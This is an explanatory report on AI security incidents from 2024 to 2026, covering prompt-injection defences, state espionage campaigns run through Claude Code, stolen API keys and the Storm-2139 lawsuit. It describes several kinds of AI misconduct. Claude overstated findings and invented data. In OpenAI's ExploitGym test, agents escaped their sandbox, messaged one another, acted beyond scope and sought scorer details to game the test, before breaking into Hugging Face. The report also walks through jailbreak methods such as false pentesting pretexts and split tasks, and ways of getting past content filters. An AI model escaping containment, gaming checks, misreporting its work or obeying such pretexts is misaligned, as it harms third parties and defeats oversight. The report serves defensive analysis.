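Acting on accounts helped here too, though these were the victims' accounts. Meta cancelled the outstanding reset links, reset the passwords again and put the affected accounts through a security check, which would shut out a hijacker who was still logged in. This came late, more than six weeks after the first hijackings. Meta discovered the breach on the day word of the method began to spread on Telegram. It might have found the breach in April by searching its logs for reset links sent to addresses the accounts had never used. Meta's March announcement had described an AI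 system that stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, though the attackers' VPN would have hidden the new location.

### Why the NCSC doesn't expect a complete fix

Meta could fix its bug permanently. David C argues in a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that prompt injection in general will probably never have such a fix. Parameterised queries, and similar fixes for buffer overflows, work because the machine processes instructions and data differently, which a language model does not. He sees detecting attacks, training the model to prefer its developer's instructions and marking some text as data as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

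This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The print server's confusion can be fixed by identifying who is making the request. A model can be made harder to confuse, but some risk remains, and the organisation has to decide whether to accept that risk. If it can't, he says, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs". To estimate the damage, he suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For Copilot before the repair, that would mean a stranger searching an employee's mail and files. Few companies would knowingly agree to that, but more than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral.

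David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. EchoLeak supports his first concern. Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim Labs' own guardrails, and buyers should probably read that recommendation with David C's second concern in mind.

David C bases his forecast on the history of SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. He fears the same pattern now that companies are adding AI to most of their applications. He hedges his forecast ("may never", "a good chance"), which leaves room for a new kind of model that does separate instructions from data.

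### Defences that work even if the model is fooled

David C recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model produces. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, was one of the first major designs of this kind. It refines Willison's earlier dual-LLM pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) explains. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return values.

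If Copilot had worked this way when the employee asked about leave, the privileged model would have seen only the question. It would have planned to search the mailbox and files, have the results summarised and show the summary. The quarantined model would have read the results, including the attacker's email. The email might still have manipulated that model's output, but it could not have added a step to the plan.

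That alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left inside the answer, and showing an answer was part of the plan. Information-flow control addresses this gap by labelling each piece of data with its origin, tracking the labels as data are combined, and refusing to send data with the wrong label to a sensitive destination. CaMeL includes this mechanism, as does FIDES, another design from 2025, which labels data by trust and confidentiality and checks the labels on every tool call against a policy. A policy for Copilot could forbid any web request whose address contains text influenced by an outside email. The image would then not have loaded, even if the email had deceived the model. However, the designers would have had to recognise that displaying an image is a way of sending data. Microsoft did recognise this, but still approved a domain that forwarded requests to outside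 servers.

Garby writes that CaMeL and FIDES both have strong reported results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and that Willison acknowledges CaMeL's effectiveness. A good benchmark score is weak evidence by itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. One was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to keep the model from obeying it. The better argument for CaMeL and FIDES is that the surrounding code enforces rules that an attacker can't change by persuading the model. The attacker has to find a mistake in the code or something harmful that the rules permit.

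These designs make an assistant less useful. Garby calls a built-in dual-LLM pattern a rigid design choice. For example, if the letting agency's employee says "do what the plumber's email asks", the planning model can't make a plan because it isn't allowed to read the email. The simpler rule about a stranger's privileges, which David C takes from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, has the same drawback. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Microsoft's option to keep external messages away from Copilot is less limiting, but Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

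Most information-flow control systems tolerate a small leak, such as one yes-or-no answer per run, which an observer can get from whether the program finishes. Garby adds that designers often deliberately relax a system's guarantee to keep it usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also objects that somebody has to write a policy for each task, and that a policy describes what the agent may release, not how much more it releases because of an injection. Suppose the letting agency lets its assistant give tenants' phone numbers to contractors. A plumber who asks honestly gets the number of the tenant with the broken boiler, but one who hides instructions in the email might get every tenant's number, and the policy would allow both.

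## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that customers were using Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

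GTG-1002's operators needed accounts with the provider, unlike an attacker using EchoLeak. They used those accounts to attack third parties, whether or not those parties had ever used Claude.

### A false job and a divided task

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. The story was plausible because companies do hire outsiders to break into their networks and report the weak points. Many of the commands used in this work, called penetration testing, are the same as in a real attack. The difference is the client's permission, which a model can't verify from a conversation.

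The operators also divided the work, using a program they had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer as well as write code. The program broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the sub-agent doing it had no access to the wider plan.

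This was a jailbreak, and Hacktron's stand-in target was a milder version of the same trick.

### What Claude did and what people did

A person entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, and reported back for approval. Once a person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords and keys, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People also decided whether to use the stolen credentials and which data to take.

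Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, partly because the accounts sent several requests per second at peak, too many for a person to type. Anthropic says that finding and exploiting a flaw typically took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting a database's contents typically took Claude two to six hours, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

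*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published the following June, describes one intrusion in more detail. It reports that Claude exploited a server-side request forgery flaw, a type that also affected custom GPTs, to send commands into the victim's internal cloud. Claude found keys and tokens there, used them to reach more machines, and compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal. A person directed the final download.

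The model's 80 to 90% share covers only the running of the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the surrounding program, and that this was the hardest part. If Anthropic had counted those hours, the model's share would have been lower. Klein also estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That is a rough guess, but it is a better measure of what the group gained than the percentage.

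Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Bans and warnings instead of a patch

The safeguard that failed was the model's assessment of who was using it. The operators didn't need a flaw in Anthropic's login, billing or coding agent, which all worked as designed. The ordinary software flaws in the case, such as the forged-request bug, were in the victims' systems, and only the victims could patch them.

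Removing the abilities that the attackers abused in Claude would have been a poor solution, because defenders need them too. Security staff use them to find weaknesses in their own networks, and Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from this case.

Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, so some presumably still worked for part of that time. It also informed affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. These measures make a repeat less likely but, unlike OpenAI's login fix, don't rule one out.

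The bans also did not help organisations that the group had already entered. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account that the attackers could use to return, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Each victim had to find and close these entry points, so the warning probably helped them more than the bans did.

Anthropic was in an unusually good position to warn the victims because Claude had kept detailed notes for the operators, listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the data it had taken. A victim's own logs would have recorded scans and logins from an unfamiliar machine, with little to connect them to Claude. According to Anthropic, sustained activity exposed the operators. That makes sense, since the individual tasks looked innocent and only their accumulation looked suspicious.

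### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. BleepingComputer asked the company for technical information but got no reply. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and could already be detected. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. That may have helped the recipients, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account.

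Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the model's output was.

Others doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, asks why models would obey attackers 90% of the time while everyone else gets flattery and refusals. But there was already some evidence against his view, since researchers at New York University had built a similar framework on a public version of ChatGPT earlier in 2025 and automated large parts of a ransomware attack.

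Ars Technica also points to the low success rate and asks whether people would have done better. Nobody can answer that without knowing how often human teams fail against similar targets. But a group can tolerate many failures if each attempt takes a few minutes of someone's attention.

The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Klein said he couldn't disclose. He did mention infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations, targets that suited the Ministry of State Security, and the operators' working hours, which were nine to six with weekends off and an apparent break for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American service where it was likely to be caught, and suggested that it wanted publicity. The group may also have wanted the best tool available.

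### Two espionage operations from 2026

The evidence was better the next year, because another company had investigated some of the same activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a Russian espionage operation labelled GTG-20006. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The operators had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it.

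The group also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, so that guests who connected could be sent to the attackers' servers. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, from July 2026, describes these attacks as seen from the affected networks and devices. Microsoft attributes them to part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It also published web domains, network addresses and file fingerprints, details of a kind that critics said the GTG-1002 report lacked.

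Microsoft found that the attackers used AI to support "a significant portion" of these operations, but it gives no percentage. Its view of the AI use is not fully independent, because it worked with Anthropic and OpenAI during the investigation. One sign of AI use that Microsoft found itself was a password-stealing program with comments explaining every choice in the code. Microsoft infers only that AI might have helped write it. These findings establish that the attacks were real but provide much less evidence about how autonomous they were.

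Anthropic gives few details of how it stopped GTG-20006. It says that in every case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners. Microsoft described the hotel attacks as ongoing at the end of July. Losing Claude would have made it harder for the group to keep rebuilding its malware, but the copies already on victims' computers didn't need Claude to run. Microsoft's measures to protect victims included new detections and advice to block a sign-in method that the group was abusing.

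GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. They took student records from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. They also ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, in which Claude repeatedly examined the software inside security products and network devices, guessed where it might be weak, wrote code to exploit the weakness, and tested the code on copies of the products in the operators' lab. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Zero-days are flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about.

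Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. The monitoring matters because the operators could try to return under new names, and it is hard to measure how much a ban delays them. The operators also kept any exploits they had finished. Manufacturers can make those exploits useless by fixing the flaws, but someone has to report the flaws to them first.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* presents the foundry as the work of two undergraduates, whereas Anthropic says that two of the operators were undergraduates. One of the two had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case is therefore weaker evidence that AI turns beginners into spies than the article implies.

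These operations support some of the criticism from 2025. Anthropic itself now writes that none of the cases depended on a technique entirely new to defenders, and that the change was in the cost of the labour. It adds that people still choose the targets and review the results. A high degree of autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm an attack does, since Anthropic reports that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

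Beaumont's point about existing detections has held up less well. Detections are of limited use against a group that rebuilds its malware each time it is detected, and there may be none for a newly discovered flaw. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the 80 to 90% figure. Later cases, such as Hacktron's attack on OpenAI, make it more plausible that a model could do such work, but they involve other operators and often newer models.

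### The study of 832 banned accounts

GTG-1002 was an extreme case. For a wider view, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts, which automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found, were only some of those banned in that period. The researchers chose them because their records were detailed enough to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

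The sample therefore leaves out attackers Anthropic never caught and those who left no detailed record because they did too little or hid it too well. The researchers also treat each account as one actor, although a group like GTG-1002 can hold several accounts.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. The most common specific use was malware development, with 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one breached machine to others in the same network. This is roughly consistent with most attackers still using Claude to write code and doing the break-in themselves.

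The researchers gave every account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model and the interface could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 on actual or possible consequences. They add the three parts because multiplying them, as older formulas do, would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The drawback of adding is that the score shows how worrying a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

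GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum. It had used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so that number would not have distinguished it from them. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the number of techniques also varies little with skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the program around the model, which has no entry in the catalogue and let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

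The most widely quoted result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that attackers are becoming more dangerous, but concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

A change in which accounts investigators documented could explain much of the rise in the share of riskier accounts. Suppose each half-year had 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, making the riskier share 33%. If investigators concentrated on serious cases in the second half and documented only 78 of the low-risk accounts, that share would rise to 56% even if attackers behaved the same way.

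The other evidence suggests a real change, but it is modest. In the second half of the year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%, which fits a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But the researchers report that the general pattern of heavy use early in an attack and light use later stayed stable. Attackers probably did shift towards live operations, though by less than the jump from 33% to 56% suggests.

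### OpenAI's cases from the same autumn

OpenAI's published cases from 2025 are much less dramatic. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI writes that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and gained no new offensive capability from its models. By then, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks used for scams, propaganda and hacking.

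OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on phishing and scripting, describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity matched Chinese intelligence interests. The users asked ChatGPT to write polite emails in several languages, aimed at targets such as Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American academics, and to help debug their tools. They were competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed detailed aspects of encrypting their malware's traffic, but then used a simple key that never changed.

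Another case study with the same main title, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) on Russian-speaking malware developers, has more in common with GTG-1002. When ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, the users asked for harmless-looking pieces, such as code for reading a browser's stored passwords, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that they had obtained anything unavailable from public sources.

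OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring different things, so their accounts differ less than they seem to. OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers an ability they lacked. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so by that standard its campaign might also count as a gain in efficiency, although a large one, equal to ten people's work. The more important difference is that Claude Code ran GTG-1002's tools itself, while ChatGPT wrote text and code for people to use. OpenAI says that the Russian-speaking group did not use its models to run any of the group's tools.

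OpenAI's findings also describe the models of 2025, and Hacktron reported a large gain in speed from a newer one the following year.

Both companies disabled the accounts and shared indicators with industry partners. Disabling an account works best when it belongs to the attacker, and less well when the attacker is using an API key stolen from a customer. It also blocks access to only one provider's models. The users in the Chinese case had been looking into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not confirm whether they did so.

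## API keys stolen from customers

Some attackers use a model through somebody else's account. In September 2026 Anthropic described one of them, a Russian-speaking criminal actor it calls GTG-50020, who had broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion the actor copied about 26 gigabytes of data and hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from it through extortion or a sale. The actor then used the same methods against AI companies.

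### How a test environment gave up its keys

The first of these companies, which Anthropic doesn't name, had a sandbox for automated evaluations. The actor got malicious instructions into the sandbox, which caused it to expose the credentials it held. These included production API keys from several AI providers, which companies use for their live services.

The attack started with a prompt injection and led to credential theft, which the company could have prevented. Hacktron's advice to keep anything worth stealing out of a sandbox applies here because an evaluation sandbox may well have to process material that nobody has checked. The sandbox probably needs some key to call a model, but a separate test key with a low spending limit would have been of little use to a thief. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal production keys from companies' installations of LiteLLM, a program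 that passes requests to many AI providers and so tends to hold a key for each.

The actor's software then switched from the actor's own keys to the stolen ones and kept attacking the company, along with unrelated targets. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure hit about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor reused a method of entry that had already worked, with small changes, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of the thirty it worked on. A person did little of the work, which helps explain the speed. The operator kept a file for each target listing what to attack, and AI agents explored the target, retested what they found and compiled the results.

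The actor's stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen times by different routes, but every attempt failed. AI companies were sensible targets because some evaluate models for providers or belong to programmes that give selected organisations access to restricted models.

### What "not compromised" covers

Anthropic states that the keys in this case came from customers' environments and that the actor never compromised Anthropic's systems. If so, customers who had kept their keys safe had no reason to change them. Anthropic is the only source for this, but the sandbox explains how the actor got the keys without breaking into Anthropic.

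The statement is narrower than it may sound. The actor was still able to use Claude, and the origin of the keys doesn't settle whether Anthropic's safeguards should have caught the attacks sooner. Anthropic can also speak only for itself, although the company had lost keys to several providers. The statement leaves out how much usage the actor charged to the company, whether the keys gave access to any stored data, and how long they kept working.

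A provider could say the same after almost any theft of customers' keys, so a customer can't conclude from it that their own key is safe.

### Free computing and cover

According to Anthropic, a stolen AI key gives a thief something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. When these affiliates found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched to those keys for their own attacks, which gave them free computing. They used one key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform, continue attacking a nonprofit, and work on a shop for stolen payment cards, which had a web address that imitated the French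 police.

Avoiding detection mattered more to GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) for exposed API keys and tested them. A proxy then spread the hacktivist's requests over the working keys. The owners were still using these keys as normal, which made the extra requests harder to notice. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

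The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. One of them, a platform for managing political campaigns, lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and built a search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement, none of whom had any part in losing the keys.

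### The market for stolen access

Stolen access sells because AI is expensive. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports offers at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. Kirk works for Okta, which sells software for managing logins. He describes a software architect who opened a bill in April and found $25,000 of usage he had not authorised, and an organisation that was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Kirk names neither victim, and these are presumably among the worst cases Okta heard about.

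Okta also examined 7 gigabytes of stolen data that someone released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy secrets from a computer, had collected it from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid API keys. A session token keeps a user logged in, so the multi-factor authentication that protected some Instagram users would not have stopped a thief who copied one.

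The small number of API keys suggests that thieves find most of them elsewhere. Anthropic says the stolen access on sale most often comes from customers who accidentally exposed keys or session tokens in public code, phone apps, websites or chatbots. Other resellers rely on free credits they collect through fraudulent accounts.

Some sellers of discounted AI access also steal their customers' credentials. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, malicious programs posing as Claude Code and other popular tools stayed on victims' computers, so if a victim reset a stolen login, the program sent the attacker the new one.

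The trade is at least two years old. In *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), the cloud security company Sysdig estimated that a thief using the most expensive models could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. The buyers included people in countries under sanctions and people whom providers had banned, so bans create some of the demand for stolen access. One user appeared to be a student in Russia working on a university project about chatbots. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed were role-play, most of it adult. Such use is embarrassing to find on a company's account, but much less serious than a break-in at another company.

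### Why suspension hurts the victim

Anthropic banned accounts associated with the ShinyHunters affiliates. Bans make sense for accounts that attackers open themselves, but a stolen key belongs to a paying customer who may have a clean record. Suspending that customer punishes the victim, and an attacker who has collected many keys, as GTG-50029 had, can keep using the others.

The provider may also have trouble telling the thief from the customer. If the stolen key belongs to the letting agency, the difference is obvious, because the agency's software sends requests about viewings and boilers while the thief asks for help scanning a server. It is much less obvious if the key belongs to a company that sells a coding assistant, whose users often ask about servers. The provider might mistake the thief for a badly behaved user of that assistant and ask the company to deal with someone who doesn't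 appear in its records.

Cancelling a stolen key, unlike suspending the account, leaves the customer's other keys working, but it stops every program that uses the stolen one. At a letting agency that uses the model to read its emails, staff would have to read them themselves for an afternoon. A company whose product depends on the model might have to tell all its customers that the product was down. The provider can avoid this interruption by issuing a second key and cancelling the first once the customer has switched, but the thief can keep using the first key until then.

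Whether a provider waits before disabling a stolen key should depend on what the thief is doing with it. If the only damage is a growing bill, the provider can spend an hour trying to reach the owner first. If the thief is using the key to break into a retail chain, the provider should disable it immediately, even if this interrupts the owner's business, because the retailer never agreed to bear the risk.

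Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes how the company handles abuse on its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Once Microsoft has confirmed the abuse, it emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends access. This works well for thefts, since the customer may not know about the theft until the email arrives. Microsoft makes an exception for severe or recurring abuse, which works less well because a thief can easily commit severe abuse through an innocent customer's account. Approved customers can have abuse monitoring turned off, in which case Microsoft stores none of their prompts and would have much less evidence if someone stole their key.

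### Limits that customers and providers can set

The simplest protection is to keep the key out of anything public. Microsoft advises customers to check code, samples and training material for keys before publishing them, which only the customer can do. After publication, anyone can search for the key, so criminals may find it before the provider finds and cancels it. One ShinyHunters affiliate, known as frkoo, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, unpack them and scan them for secrets with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that defenders can also use. A key inside a phone app is in effect public, so developers should keep it on their own server and have the app send its requests there.

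A spending cap limits the bill, provided the provider offers one and the customer chooses the amount. Suppose the letting agency normally spends $300 a month and sets a monthly cap of $500. A thief can cost it at most $500, but might use it all on the first morning and leave the agency without its assistant until the next month. A daily cap is safer, because attackers can work quickly. Sysdig recorded 61,000 requests by attackers within three hours in July 2024. Caps do less against an attacker who uses a stolen key to hide their identity. Hacktron's entire image-decoder campaign used less than $3,000 of model time, which a large company's cap could easily allow.

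Kirk also recommends address limits, which make a key work only from network addresses the customer has approved. The provider has to support these limits, and the customer has to supply the list of addresses. Address limits would probably have stopped GTG-50029 from using any key that had them, because the hacktivist found keys in public containers and used them from elsewhere. The limits suit a company server with a fixed address better than staff who work from trains and hotels. They also fail if the attacker can send requests from inside the victim's network.

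Providers and customers both have a part in detecting unusual activity. The provider can notice that a key is suddenly active at night, from a new country or for a new kind of work, but only the customer knows whether there is a legitimate reason, such as a new office in that country. Customers can also watch for changes that a thief is likely to make. Sysdig saw attackers on Amazon's cloud turn off the recording of prompts and activate models that the customer had never enabled. A more basic log still recorded both actions, so a customer could set an alert for either.

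Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one. The customer normally does this, though the provider can also cancel a key. Microsoft recommends rotating keys on a regular schedule, which ends a thief's access even if nobody has noticed the theft. With monthly rotation, a stolen key would work for about two weeks on average.

Replacing a stolen key doesn't help if the thief has another way back in. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and logins in victims' accounts so that they could keep their access after a victim replaced the stolen ones. The customer therefore has to replace the key it knows was stolen, delete every key it doesn't recognise and remove any malware. For live systems, Microsoft prefers that customers use its identity service, Entra ID, instead of API keys, with permissions based on each user's role.

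### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has also sued people over stolen keys. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service. It alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, though it doesn't know exactly how.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. Many of the images that users made were sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented.

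One tool, de3u, gave users a simple page for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Another program forwarded the requests to Microsoft with a stolen key. According to the complaint, de3u also tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewording prompts, and it reported when the service had rejected one, which helped the group work out how to get past the filters.

Microsoft filed the lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* reports that Microsoft filed it under seal and that the court unsealed it in mid-January. The suit was originally against ten unnamed people. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the people it accuses: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom,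 Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam.

The first of Microsoft's seven claims is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse. Microsoft alleges that the defendants accessed its computers without authorisation and caused losses above the required $5,000 in a year. The keys were genuine, so the claim depends on Microsoft having authorised its customers rather than anyone who held a key. That seems right, since a person who enters a house with a copied key is still trespassing.

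Microsoft's two claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act are more adventurous. The law prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works and supplying tools for doing so. Microsoft treats its key system as a lock on its software, and it makes a similar argument about its content filters. If a court accepted the argument about filters, someone who jailbroke a model from their own paid account might also be breaking the law. As an alternative to compensation for its actual losses, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim.

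The remaining claims are racketeering, trespass on Microsoft's property, interference with its customers' contracts, and false designation of origin. Microsoft makes the last claim because the images carried its trademark in their metadata. Because Yuen's version of the forwarding program was built for Google's cloud, Microsoft accuses Yuen of supplying the tools and of racketeering, but not of breaking into Microsoft's computers.

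Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys it had identified, which ended their misuse. It says the misuse would otherwise have continued after September 2024. By Microsoft's account, the group still kept the scheme going until at least January 2025. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Members then began to blame one another, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to inform on others. Somebody posted the lawyers' personal details online.

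Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and in February 2025 it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the US and abroad. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of such cases, says the seizure of domains cut off the group's income but mentions no judgment, damages or arrests. It reports arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another, so Microsoft would probably have added any similar result here.

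## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The incident doesn't fit well under either platform compromise or model manipulation, because no outsider had broken into OpenAI and no user had steered the agents towards Hugging Face.

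To Hugging Face, the incident looked like a platform compromise. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on a server, then moved through the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew the source of the attack, suggested that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The case is stranger for OpenAI because the intruder was its own software, running in a test that OpenAI staff had started.

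### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to write a working attack that exploits a known software flaw. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced its models' refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved.

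The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. They could install software through one internal service that fetched it for them. This service had flaws that its maker didn't know about, and the agents exploited them to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave one another messages, although each was supposed to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed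 on the message board.

OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked. The models had already found a way to produce the secret strings that count as proof of success, but they reasoned in writing as if the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the models could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

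The case somewhat resembles indirect prompt injection, since agents read text that others had left on the message board and abandoned their assigned work. But the text came from other agents in the same tests, not from an attacker, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

### From the first warnings to the technical report

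OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of these dates:

- 12 May: An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet through the internal service. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
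- 5 July: The agents' activity had overloaded the service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took it offline and had a rebuilt version running the next day.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
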